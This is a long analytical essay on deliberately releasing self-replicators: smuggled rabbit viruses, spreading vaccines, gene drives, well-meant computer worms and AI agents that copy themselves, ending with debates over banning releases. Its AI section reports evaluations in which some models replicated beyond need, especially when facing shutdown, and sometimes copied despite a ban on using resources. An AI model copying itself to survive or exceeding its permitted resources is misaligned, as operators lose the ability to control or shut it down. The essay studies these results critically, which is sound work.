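In 1996 a group that included ten regional councils applied to release the rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus in New Zealand. On 2 July 1997 the deputy director-general of agriculture refused. Somebody smuggled the virus in anyway, and in late August it was killing rabbits near Cromwell, in the South Island. Some farmers then minced the organs of dead rabbits in kitchen blenders, poured the diluted mixture over bait and spread it on their land.

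The Otago Daily Times (1997) reported that ministry staff were soon admitting in private that they could not eradicate the virus. The government gave up and legalized it, and farmers could then buy it. In March 1998 Parliament passed the *Biosecurity (Rabbit Calicivirus) Amendment Act 1998*, which exempted the virus from a section of the law on animals. The people who broke the law therefore got the policy they wanted, whereas if they had illegally built a dam, the government could have made them take it down.

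The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment investigated why normally law-abiding people had helped to spread the virus. Since 1979 the government had shifted the cost of rabbit control onto farmers, while ministers and scientists kept telling them that biological control was the answer. Farmers had watched six years of research and knew the results well. The refusal seemed unfair to many of them because the official had concluded that the virus posed no threat to people or other species. He turned down the application largely because he doubted that the virus would work and that the applicants could manage it properly, although such doubts had carried little weight in earlier decisions on biological control.

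The commissioner accepted that the import was wrong, but called it a failure of the whole system and warned against looking only for culprits. He argued that biosecurity laws depend on people thinking them fair, because they have to be largely self-policing. That is a reason to explain refusals well and to help the people who lose out from them, but not to approve a dangerous release because somebody might otherwise do it illegally. The commissioner did not suggest that it was. Still, one smuggler can defeat a ban that thousands of farmers obey, which also matters in the debate over who may decide on a release.

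Rabbit numbers fell sharply at first and vegetation recovered in the dry parts of the South Island, but these benefits did not last everywhere. By 2007 rabbits were showing signs of immunity, and Te Ara reports that some farmers had gone back to poison.

### Vaccines that spread by themselves

In Spain, where rabbits are native and several endangered predators depend on them, researchers tried to save rabbits with a spreading virus. Catching and injecting every wild rabbit is impractical, so they engineered a weakened myxoma virus to carry a protein from the haemorrhagic disease virus. One harmless infection would protect a rabbit against both myxomatosis and haemorrhagic disease, and might then pass to its neighbours.

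In 2001, Torres and colleagues described the first field trial. They injected 76 of the roughly 300 rabbits on Isla del Aire, a 34-hectare island off Menorca. All 76 developed antibodies against both diseases, as did about half of the uninjected rabbits. The team saw no harmful effects. The trial is good evidence that such a vaccine can spread, but it was too short and too small to show how the virus would evolve over many years among millions of rabbits.

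Supporters of these vaccines don't necessarily want them to spread forever. If each immunised animal passes the vaccine to R others on average, and R is below 1, every injection eventually immunises about

1 / (1 − R)

animals, counting the one injected, and then the chain dies out. With R at 0.5 each injection protects two animals, and with R at 0.9 it protects ten. The most useful vaccines are therefore the ones closest to the point at which they would sustain themselves. A mutation that raised R from 0.9 to 1.1 would turn a self-limiting release into a self-sustaining one, and myxoma virus in Australia evolved in just this direction, towards better transmission.

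In 2022 Filippa Lentzos and colleagues argued in *Science* that researchers were eroding a long-standing norm against releasing engineered viruses that spread. They said such viruses are too unstable and unpredictable outside the laboratory, and that developers had not shown how regulators could ever judge them safe. Developers reply that they can make a vaccine by modifying a harmless virus that is already common in the target species. The most likely mutation would then be the loss of the added gene, which would leave the ordinary virus. This is a good answer when the parent virus is harmless, but a much weaker one for myxoma virus, which has regained lethality before.

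Countries' interests also conflict. A virus that protected rabbits would be welcome in Spain but disastrous for Australian farmers, and the illegal import into New Zealand shows that people do carry rabbit viruses across the sea.

### Gene drives

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that gets into more than its normal share of offspring. An animal usually passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its young. Most engineered drives use CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. When an animal inherits the drive from one parent, CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Nearly all of the animal's young then inherit the drive.

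The effect on a population is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let p be the share of gene copies in the population that carry the drive, and let c be the proportion of attempts in which the drive copies itself successfully. If animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, the share in the next generation is

p′ = p × [1 + c(1 − p)]

A perfect drive (c = 1) almost doubles its share every generation while it is rare. It would go from 1 per cent to about 72 per cent in seven generations and to more than 99 per cent in nine, whereas an ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at around 1 per cent. A drive can also spread while harming its carriers. If copying succeeds nine times in ten, a rare drive becomes more common even if it kills 45 per cent of carriers before they breed, because 1.9 × 0.55 is slightly more than 1.

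Some gene drives are meant to change a population, for example by making mosquitoes unable to transmit malaria, and others to reduce or eliminate it. Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College London and Oxford, works on a drive that disrupts a gene called *doublesex*. Females with two copies of the drive are sterile, but females with one copy can still breed, so the drive can become common before the population collapses. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that the drive controlled mosquitoes in large laboratory cages over the course of a year. In December 2025, Target Malaria published results for a drive that also produces mostly males. This drive eliminated caged populations without generating resistance.

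Resistance is the most likely way for a gene drive to fail. Sometimes a cell repairs the cut without copying the drive, and leaves a sequence that the drive can no longer cut. Animals with that sequence are immune to the drive, and if the drive is harmful, they leave more offspring than animals that carry it. A caged mosquito population is a tiny fraction of the size of a wild one, so a resistant mutation too rare to appear in any cage could still appear many times in the wild.

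Some researchers had hoped that resistance would make drives safer by limiting their spread. Noble, Adlam and colleagues tested this in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (2018), using mathematical models based on existing experimental data. They found that resistance would stop a drive designed to alter a population from reaching every animal in a large population. But even the least effective drives then known were likely to be highly invasive. Releasing a few animals would often be enough for the drive to invade the local population, and very little movement between populations would then carry it to others. If the models are right, a drive released in a small field trial may spread beyond the trial site, as happened in the Murray Valley trials.

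The result counts most heavily against using these drives for local problems. In 2016 New Zealand announced a programme to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and it was reportedly considering gene drives. New Zealanders had earlier brought in the stoats to control rabbits. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) warns about accidental spread and argues for other designs. The possums are native to Australia, so a drive that crossed the Tasman Sea could wipe out animals that Australians want to keep. The objection is weaker against a malaria drive, whose designers want it to spread through all wild populations of the target species.

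A self-sustaining drive contains everything it needs to keep spreading, and standard designs are of this kind. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*, note that these have no mechanism for confining them to a target population. Researchers have proposed several self-limiting or confined alternatives:

- A split drive keeps the cutting enzyme and its guide in separate places in the genome. One part spreads only while it meets the other, which gets no help and gradually disappears.
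- A daisy-chain drive has several parts, each of which drives the next. Nothing drives the part at the base, so it dies out, and then each of the others loses its driver in turn.
- A threshold drive spreads only if its carriers make up more than a certain share of the population. A few strays in a neighbouring country should therefore die out.

These designs need larger or repeated releases, which cost more. Another proposal is to release a reversal drive that overwrites an earlier drive if something goes wrong. This might undo the harm, but the reversal drive would have to catch up with a drive that had already begun to spread. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* points out that the reversal drive would itself leave synthetic DNA in the wild population.

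The case for going ahead is the number of people who die of malaria. The World Health Organization counted 610,000 deaths in 2024, most of them in Africa. If a gene drive could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 61,000 more deaths. Nobody yet knows whether it could. Bed nets, insecticides, drugs and vaccines already save many people, and Target Malaria presents gene drives as an addition to them. Its researchers also cite studies suggesting that other animals don't depend on these mosquitoes for food. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition of critics in Burkina Faso, wants a moratorium because the ecological effects could be unpredictable. Both the deaths and the uncertainty are good reasons to do more research in cages, but once researchers have learned all they can that way, the deaths are a reason to release the mosquitoes and the remaining uncertainty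 is a reason not to.

No one has released gene-drive mosquitoes in the wild, according to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*, and there appears to be no public record of anyone releasing any other engineered gene-drive organism. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030. In June 2026, scientists at the Ifakara Health Institute in Tanzania presented their own gene-drive mosquitoes, which are designed not to transmit malaria.

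In August 2025 Burkina Faso ended the project that had come closest to a gene drive trial. On 11 August Target Malaria's team there released about 16,000 modified male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan. These mosquitoes produced mostly male offspring but carried no gene drive. Target Malaria (2025) says the national biosafety and environmental agencies had authorised the release in July, an ethics committee had approved it, and the local communities had agreed. On 18 August the authorities suspended the work and sealed the facilities. On 22 August the research ministry ended the project, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty, and said the remaining samples would be destroyed.

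Burkina Faso has close to 30,000 malaria deaths a year, so the government's decision to withdraw permission may lead to more deaths. But withdrawing it a week after the release could still be effective, because a modification without a drive should fade from the wild population. If the modification had included a self-sustaining drive, withdrawing July's permission in August might not have stopped it from spreading.

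### Would machines behave like organisms?

Mutation was a large part of why the rabbit viruses were unpredictable, but engineers might be able to build machines that hardly mutate. Researchers measured between 3.3 and 4.7 changes per thousand genetic letters per year in Australian rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus. If that rate held across the virus's whole genome of about 7,400 letters, each line of descent would collect about 24 to 35 changes a year. The error correction that Ellery and Eiben want for replicators would make the error rate many orders of magnitude lower.

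Any mutants that did appear might be worse, though. Myxoma virus became less deadly for a time because it needed living rabbits to spread. A machine that copies itself from rock needs no host, so selection would not favor less harmful versions. Selection might well make the machine worse at its job. If machines are released to clean up a pollutant, a mutant that stops cleaning and uses all its energy for copying will leave more offspring than the others, and eventually most of the machines may do no cleaning.

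Engineers could also choose what machines need in order to copy themselves. The rabbit viruses can multiply only in rabbits and a few related animals. That protected sheep and people, but it did little to confine the viruses, because rabbits lived nearly everywhere the viruses went. Containment depends on where the necessary material can be found, and a machine that needed only sunlight and common minerals could go almost anywhere. A machine with a vitamin architecture should be much easier to confine than these viruses were, and the history of rabbit control is not evidence against that.

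The release that best fits this ideal took place on Marion Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, where more than 2,000 feral cats were killing about 45,000 birds a year. *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* describes how people released a cat virus there in 1977. Within five years only about 600 cats remained, and people removed those by trapping and hunting. The island has had no cats since 1991, so the virus no longer has a host there. Although the island was remote and the cats were the virus's only host, eradicating them still required methods that don't self-replicate.

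Self-replicating machines would lack the natural enemies that help control organisms, though even that control is imperfect. Australian rabbits became much more resistant to myxomatosis in seven generations. Rabbits in the cooler, wetter parts of the country also had some protection against haemorrhagic disease from the start, because a harmless relative of the virus was already circulating among them. No animal has evolved an immune response to a metal machine, and no predator eats one. Rust, dust and wear would destroy some of the machines, but they wouldn't become more effective as the machines multiplied. People would have to invent and maintain any enemy that became more effective in this way.

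People's behaviour in these cases applies to machines more directly than the biology does. Australian landholders moved infected rabbits, a French doctor relied on his enclosure to contain the virus, and New Zealand farmers spread an illegal virus that they thought would save their farms. A useful replicating machine would create the same temptations, and it might be worth much more to people than an infected rabbit. An estimate of how far released machines could spread in a year should therefore include how far people could transport them by truck, as well as how far the machines could crawl or be carried by the wind.

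## What happened when self-copying programs were released on purpose?

Computer programs are the only artificial replicators that people have released many times. They can spread much faster than a rabbit disease, because a computer can copy a program in a fraction of a second without using up any material. Many of their authors wanted to cause damage or become famous. Cases in which the author meant well, or at least meant no harm, are more useful for the ethics of release, because anyone who released machines to avert a catastrophe would presumably mean well too.

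### The case for useful viruses

Fred Cohen began experimenting with computer viruses in 1983, as a graduate student at the University of Southern California. Cohen (1984), in *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, reported that the administrators of the systems he used had known about and agreed to every experiment. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself. The definition doesn't mention harm, and Cohen came to believe that viruses could do useful work. Zandi (2014), in *Computer Virus*, describes Cohen's main example, the maintenance virus, which would delete old files, free disk space and check for errors so that administrators didn't have to.

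In Alive's *Interview with Fred Cohen*, Cohen argued that good and bad depend on context, since even an extremely malicious virus might seem beneficial if people used it against an enemy. He thought it unethical to deny that benevolent viruses exist when researchers had published examples. He also likened his critics to people who would suppress useful applications of nuclear physics because nuclear weapons exist. This is a fair defence of research and publication, but it does little to justify release, because researchers can study a virus and publish their work without releasing it.

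Cohen offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus. According to *Are There Good Viruses?*, an undated web guide, he had not yet paid anyone.

### Bontchev's objections

Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, replied in 1994 with *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* He asked members of an online forum why they disliked the idea of a "good" virus and sorted their answers into twelve objections. He did not judge whether each was a good reason, but assumed that a virus would have to overcome all twelve before users would accept it.

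Several objections concern control. The author of a virus can't predict which machines it will reach, some of which may not exist yet. If he finds a bug later, he has almost no way to recall every copy. Having the virus ask for permission each time would help, but Bontchev imagines a hospital computer that pauses for an answer when a patient's life depends on the next program it runs. A virus also uses other people's disk space and processing time, and it sets off antivirus alarms that take as much work to investigate as a real infection. An attacker could also hijack a good virus, just as he could a replicating machine.

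Changing other people's data without permission is usually considered wrong, and often illegal, even if the change is an improvement. In *Viruses Are Good for You*, Dibbell (1995) interviewed a virus writer known as Hellraiser, who came to a similar view on his own. He had released destructive viruses, then resolved to write only more or less harmless ones, and finally stopped writing viruses altogether because he thought it wrong to "pollute" other people's systems at all.

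The most damaging objection to actual proposals was that an ordinary program could do the same job. Bontchev applied this necessity test to four supposedly beneficial viruses. One encrypted disks to protect their owners' privacy, but it worked so slowly that it was practical only with the copying switched off. Cohen's maintenance virus entered only machines where the administrator had placed a special file, and it killed copies that did too little work. Bontchev accepted that this solved most of the problems of control and consent. But each machine could already delete its own temporary files on a schedule without the virus, and an attacker could easily alter the virus to enter machines without the file.

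Bontchev did not reject self-copying programs altogether. He set conditions for an acceptable one:

- It enters a machine only after the owner has actively asked for it.
- The program and the machine prove their identities to each other with cryptographic signatures.
- It keeps one self-contained copy on each machine, modifies no other programs without authorisation, and uses negligible resources.
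- Its author can send every copy an update or an order to stop, and an owner can shut down the copy on his own machine.
- It does a job that copying does better than an ordinary program could.
- Its author accepts part of the responsibility if it turns up where nobody wants it.

His best example was antivirus software that copied its own updates to every computer joining a company's network. Users could refuse, but then they lost access to the network. Their choice was limited, though the company owned the network.

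An earlier experiment at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto met only some of these conditions. In 1982 two researchers described a program that spread to idle computers on the local network and used them for animation work. The program could not check its copies for errors, and copies left running overnight sometimes became corrupted and crashed machines across the network. The researchers stopped the experiments, although no hostile user or outsider's computer had been involved.

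Bontchev thought the two sides were mostly arguing about different things, because Cohen's definition was broad enough to include a file manager used to copy itself. Spafford (1994) made a similar complaint about compilers and text editors. They have a point. A program that can run only on machines whose owners allow it has hardly been released, because the need for permission acts as a barrier. The real dispute is about programs that spread without permission.

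A worm is a self-copying program that spreads by itself instead of attaching to another program. In *Benevolent Worms*, Schneier (2008) argued that no worm could be designed to have the virtues of good software distribution. Good distribution lets users choose whether to install something and remove it later, but every such choice makes a worm spread less well. An author who wants a worm to reach computers whose owners never install updates therefore has a reason to leave those choices out.

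### Welchia

In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, slowing the internet and making computers restart. Microsoft had already published a patch, but many people had not installed it. About a week later somebody released a second worm, Welchia, also called Nachi. It entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster if it was there, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer.

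UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* said that Welchia would also reportedly delete itself on 1 January 2004. In InternetNews' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions*, the security analyst Ken Dunham guessed that the worm's author wanted it to keep patching machines until most of them were safe. The author seems never to have come forward, so we can only infer the good intention from what the program did.

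Welchia caused most of its harm by flooding networks with traffic as it searched for more machines to enter, rather than through the repair itself. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported that it disrupted Air Canada's reservation system, so passengers in Vancouver had to queue to check in by hand. In Kentucky it affected hundreds and perhaps thousands of state computers, including those that handled food stamps, child support and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The worm was apparently meant to help clean up after Blaster, but Symantec, the antivirus company, said it was stopping administrators from doing so and raised the worm's threat rating from level 2 to level 4.

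People disagreed most about the size of the damage to the US Navy's network. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that the Welchia worm slowed web services on 50,000 computers almost to a standstill. In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Weaver (2003) cited a report that three quarters of the network was unusable, and thought the case should put an end to the idea of defensive worms. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) gives a milder account, saying that the network did not fully crash and people could still use the programs on their own computers. A Navy spokeswoman said the worm had affected only the unclassified part of the network, according to IT World Canada.

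Blaster had not harmed these computers, because the Navy's antivirus software already recognised it. The Navy also had Microsoft's patch and planned to install it that week, but was testing it first because earlier patches had caused trouble. Welchia's author had no way of knowing this, and the worm infected unpatched computers whether their owners were being cautious or negligent.

On 23 September, the State Department also lost the use of its system for checking visa applicants against records of criminals and suspected terrorists. ESJ's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) says that no US visa could be issued anywhere for nine hours. The worm may not have reached the system itself. In IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, a spokeswoman denied that it had, and the department had quarantined the surrounding network.

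Welchia's expiry date prevented none of this, because it let the worm run for about four and a half months and the Navy's network was in trouble within hours.

In defense of Welchia's author, an infected computer attacks other people's computers, so an owner who ignores a patch puts others at risk too. Welchia must also have patched a great many machines, and nobody seems to have counted the attacks this prevented, so it is hard to prove that the worm did more harm than good overall. But its author could not have known the overall effect before releasing it either, and the worm harmed many people who had not been careless.

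Somebody released a new version of the Welchia worm, Welchia.B, on 12 February 2004. Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) describes how it removed the Mydoom.A worm and downloaded Microsoft patches. Mydoom.A's author had programmed that worm to stop spreading the same day.

### The Morris worm and Hajime

Welchia's author could have learned from a famous earlier case. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that was meant to spread quietly and expose weaknesses in computer security. He released it on purpose but did not intend the damage, although Bontchev calls the release itself accidental. The worm did not destroy files, but it made so many copies of itself that the computers running it slowed down or crashed. A common estimate is that it reached 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Damage figures from those days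 may be unreliable. Dibbell notes that one antivirus pioneer first overestimated the harm by a factor of ten.

As a safeguard, Morris had the worm check whether a computer already had a copy and normally leave it alone if so. But he worried that administrators would fake a positive answer to keep the worm out, so he had it ignore the answer one time in seven, which turned out to be far too often. Anyone who designs a replicator to keep working against opposition will be tempted to weaken its limits on copying for the same reason.

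When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend arranged an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the worm had clogged the network and the message arrived too late to help much. A court convicted him in 1990 and sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, the judges held that prosecutors had to prove that he meant to gain access without authorisation, but not that he meant to cause damage. The law therefore treated uninvited entry as a wrong in itself, much as Hellraiser later did.

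A later vigilante program, Hajime, gave its author more control. It appeared in October 2016, when a program called Mirai was taking over cameras, routers and similar devices and using them to attack websites. Hajime entered the same kinds of devices and closed some of the routes Mirai used. It displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be "just a white hat", meaning a hacker with good intentions. In April 2017 the security company Kaspersky estimated that Hajime was on nearly 300,000 devices.

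Researchers found no attack functions in Hajime, and it does not seem to have caused disruption on Welchia's scale. Its protection was weak, though, because restarting a device removed Hajime and left the device as vulnerable as before. The author could also send new instructions to every copy. That meets one of Bontchev's conditions, but it also let an anonymous stranger repurpose hundreds of thousands of devices at any time. Their owners had to trust him, and most of them didn't know he had access.

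### Cleaning up without copying

Authorities have since removed malicious programs from other people's computers without releasing anything that spreads. In 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete hidden access points that hackers had left on hundreds of American email servers. It deleted only the access points and left the owners to patch the underlying flaw.

A case announced in January 2025 is a closer comparison to Welchia, because the program being removed could spread through USB drives. It was a version of PlugX, which hackers working for the Chinese government had used to steal information. French investigators and a French security company had gained control of a server that sent commands to the copies, and PlugX already had a command to delete itself. The FBI tested this command to make sure it did no other harm, obtained warrants, and sent it to about 4,200 computers in the United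 States.

The owners did not agree to this in advance, just as the Navy did not agree to Welchia. But the operation was easier to defend because a judge had approved it, the FBI knew which computers it was contacting, and the FBI could stop at any time by sending no more commands. The operation could not reach machines that were offline or outside the warrants, which a worm might have reached, but for clean-ups of this kind, keeping control matters more than reaching those machines.

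### AI agents that copy themselves

All the programs described so far copied themselves by following fixed instructions. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools to run commands on a computer, might decide when to copy itself and work out how. To make a fully independent copy, it would have to copy its weights, the large set of numbers that make up the trained model, and run them on another suitable computer.

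In April 2025 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of tests that divides self-replication into obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only 9 on the hardest versions. Models could rent computers and copy weights with only simple protection, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

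*RepliBench* measured agents' ability to copy themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether agents would do so without being told to. They gave 21 models two jobs on an isolated group of computers, with ten trials of each job per model. In one job, the agent ran a service that was receiving too many requests and had to reduce the load to a healthy level. In the other, an outside process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. The team recorded how often an agent made more copies than the job required, which they called overuse.

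| Model | Overuse when overloaded | Overuse when facing shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32b | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 0% | 0% |

A model's ability to copy itself was a poor guide to whether it would make more copies than it needed. Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every trial of the overload job, but over ten trials Qwen made 66 copies and Claude made 20, which was all the job needed. Behaviour in the overload job was also a poor guide to behaviour under threat of shutdown. The two Claude models looked among the safest in the overload job but were among the worst when facing shutdown.

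With only ten trials, a model that never overused could still do so up to about a quarter of the time, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. In the overload job, the team also tried forbidding agents to use the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying, and o4-mini copied in two trials instead of nine. When the team added a threat of shutdown, o4-mini copied in three. Zhang and colleagues read this as a worrying tendency to ignore limits when survival is at stake, but copying rose by only one trial, although overuse did rise from none to two. They also credit the Claude models in general with obeying the ban, but in their own results Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in all ten trials.

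It is also debatable how much of this was disobedience. In the shutdown job, the agent's stated primary mission was to keep the service continuously available. An agent that set up a separate copy beyond the reach of the shutdowns was carrying out that mission, and the researchers counted this both as an escape and as completing the task. The result is still a warning, because real operators write instructions like these without thinking about copying. But it reflects a poorly limited instruction at least as much as a wish to survive.

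The cluster's management software did most of the copying. The agents asked it to run more copies of a service, as a human administrator would. The commercial models ran on their companies' own computers throughout, so agents using them cannot have copied the models' weights. The study cites other tests, by Pan and colleagues, in which 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves from start to finish. The newest models in the study's own main results date from spring 2025, and later models may be more capable or more restrained.

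None of these experiments was a release, since the researchers kept the agents in controlled environments. Putting such an agent on the public internet and leaving it free to copy itself would be a deliberate release, even if the agent was meant only to earn money or run a useful service. For now, the agent would be easier to shut down than Blaster and Welchia because it would depend on more computing power. Those worms could run on ordinary office computers, while each open model in the *Agent Matrix* tests had four powerful graphics processors. A hosting company can switch those processors off, and a company that supplies a model over the internet can cut off access to it. But both companies would have a reason to leave the agent running if it paid its own bills.

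## Should every release into the natural environment be banned?

Some of the strictest rules against releasing replicators come from people who wanted to build them. In February 1999, the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, on developing molecular nanotechnology safely, and Eric Drexler and Ralph Merkle took part. The resulting draft guidelines (version 3.7, June 2000) state that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Evolution within a replicating factory and mutation outside sealed laboratories are only "discouraged", so the stronger wording about replication was probably deliberate.

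The rule has no exception for emergencies. Another principle in the draft is that international restrictions should allow defensive measures by responsible countries, but the draft does not specify whether those measures could include a defensive replicator released into the environment.

Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, repeats his call, first made in 2000, for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with non-biological autonomous foraging replicators, which are hardware machines that find their own material. He exempted living organisms because he thought the US National Institutes of Health's safety guidelines already covered them, and software simulations because he thought they were essential preparation. He also quotes Drexler and Christopher Phoenix, who concluded in 2004 that the construction of "anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine"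 can and should be prohibited.

### What these rules forbid

All three rules go further than a ban on release. The Foresight rule prohibits any replicator that could survive in the natural environment, even if it never leaves a locked laboratory. Freitas would have stopped the experiments, and Phoenix and Drexler would forbid building the machines.

The Foresight rule is also looser than a ban on release in one way. Suppose someone scatters machines with a vitamin architecture over a polluted field, where they work for a month and cannot copy themselves because the vitamin is missing. This is a deliberate release, but the machines comply with the rule. If the owner then sprays the vitamin over the field, it is hard to tell whether the field still counts as an "uncontrolled environment".

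The rule seems to have softened over time. In the later versions, Jacobstein turned the guidelines into scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Lewis (2009) reads the 2006 version as still prohibiting autonomous replicators, but the sentence he quotes from it only describes manufacturing as using safe designs that require "no autonomous replication". It does not address releasing replicators for other purposes. Jacobstein also saw possible uses for non-autonomous replicators in medicine, environmental monitoring and natural disaster response, besides the defensive "immune system" he thought people might deploy.

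Lewis quotes a different objection from Martine Rothblatt, who complained that the guidelines treat self-replication as unnecessary and unlikely, yet devote nearly half their length to it. This is a little unfair, since people often write long rules about things they hope nobody will do. Rothblatt proposed a treaty that would give one international organisation the exclusive right to produce replicators, which shows that a flat ban is not the only strict option.

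### Why a ban looks cheap

In 1986 Drexler imagined robots the size of bacteria that would build products and copies of themselves. By 2004 he had changed his mind about the self-copying. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, his paper with Phoenix, proposes making products in factories instead. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release about the paper, describes rows of simple robot arms, as on an assembly line. An arm removed from the factory would be inert, like a light bulb removed from its socket. The factory could not move itself, and it would need a supply of purified raw materials to build anything. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler adds that systems that do not replicate are simpler and more efficient.

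Freitas quotes a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology of five abilities that a free-living replicator would need in one small package: moving about, protecting itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, storing and reading its own blueprints, breaking down whatever it finds into usable feedstock, and building. A factory that people shelter and supply doesn't need to move, protect itself or break down found materials, so an engineer who wants products has no reason to add these abilities. Phoenix, who was the center's director of research, concluded that runaway replication could only come from a deliberate and difficult engineering project.

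Factories can still provide exponential growth. Suppose a factory can build either another factory or a billion small devices in a week. After ten weeks of doubling, one factory becomes 1,024. If they all switch to making devices in the eleventh week, they produce about a trillion, none of which can copy itself. A single free-living replicator would need 40 doublings to reach the same number. People could stop the factories' growth at any point by withholding raw materials.

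Bontchev's *necessity test* for useful computer viruses was whether something that does not replicate could achieve the same end. For ordinary manufacturing it almost certainly could, so a release fails the test. This compares two designs on paper, since nobody has built either kind of machine. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the details, because industry already gets insulin from bacteria kept in vats. A ban on release would cost manufacturers very little.

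### What it leaves open for emergencies

The argument is less decisive in an emergency, because factories take time to build and people have to carry the products to where they are needed. Even then, replication may be less necessary than it first appears. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas considers how people might clear the air of floating replicators that could blot out the sun. He prefers to use robots that cannot copy themselves, each trailing a piece of very fine net. An 88-kilogram load launched from each of a million sites, roughly one per town, could cover the Earth with a net that would sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. Several sweeps might be necessary, and the operators would need some way to deal with insects and birds that had breathed in the replicators.

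The loads add up to 88,000 tonnes, which is not much for an industrial civilisation. But there might be only a few hours' warning, so the robots would have to be ready beforehand. In this case people can do without replication if they have prepared.

When people can foresee a threat and reach it, they can usually stockpile factory-built machines instead of releasing replicators. An emergency release is more likely to pass the necessity test when the threat is a surprise, when it is too far away for anyone to deliver enough equipment, or when the disaster has destroyed the factories. A release could also be necessary when governments have failed to prepare for a danger they had known about for years, because the people who would die without it are not to blame for the neglect. But a government that expects to be able to release replicators has less reason to pay for a stockpile, which is an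 argument for banning such releases well in advance.

Passing the necessity test isn't enough to justify a release either, because a replicator that is the only way to stop a disaster may still be likely to cause a worse one.

### Giving up the research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wanted to go much further. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, summarises the new danger as the possibility that all three could produce things that, unlike guns, copy themselves. Joy thought that no shield against such things could be ready in time. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies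 and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy accepted that this would have victims. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) cites a newspaper report in which he suggested that scientists might have to stop manipulating genes even if a new therapy could save a child from incurable cancer. That is a hard thing to ask, but it follows from his premises, because research with a serious chance of killing everyone would endanger the child too.

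Joy's critics mostly deny that relinquishment would reduce the chance. Freitas gives two reasons: attempts to block the research will fail, and they will mainly slow down the responsible groups that would otherwise have developed defences. Reynolds, a law professor, describes four problems with a prohibition:

- *Definition.* A narrow ban on building certain devices leaves nearly all the preparatory research legal and drives only the last stages underground. A broad one would take in chip-making and much of biotechnology.
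- *Concealment.* Researchers in 2003 worked with computers and with microscopes that laboratories often built themselves, so inspectors would have had nothing like a uranium enrichment plant to look for.
- *Bureaucracy.* Officials would have to approve any research near the boundary, which would slow honest scientists without stopping secret ones.
- *Perfection.* A ban that stops 99.999 per cent of the research leaves the rest to a few rogue states, which then have a monopoly on a powerful technology.

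The Foresight Guidelines make the last point too, with a figure of 99.99 per cent. Hughes supports it with the record of arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no means of inspection, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after it. He adds that giving up these technologies might leave people more exposed to natural dangers such as new diseases and asteroid impacts. He still accepts Joy's view of the danger and wants international agencies with the power to inspect and enforce.

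Freitas also quotes a historical example from Reynolds. Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and Reynolds says that, as a result, German missiles fell on London instead of British ones on Germany. The example is weaker than it sounds, because nearly seventy years passed between the law and the missiles, and the ban did not stop the British government from paying for its own experiments.

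It is also unclear how far Joy held to his position. Reynolds notes reports that Joy had qualified it within months, and later reports in which he seemed to return to it. Freitas quotes him in 2003 as wanting to "give the good guys a head start", which sounds much closer to his critics' position.

### Do the replies work against a ban on release?

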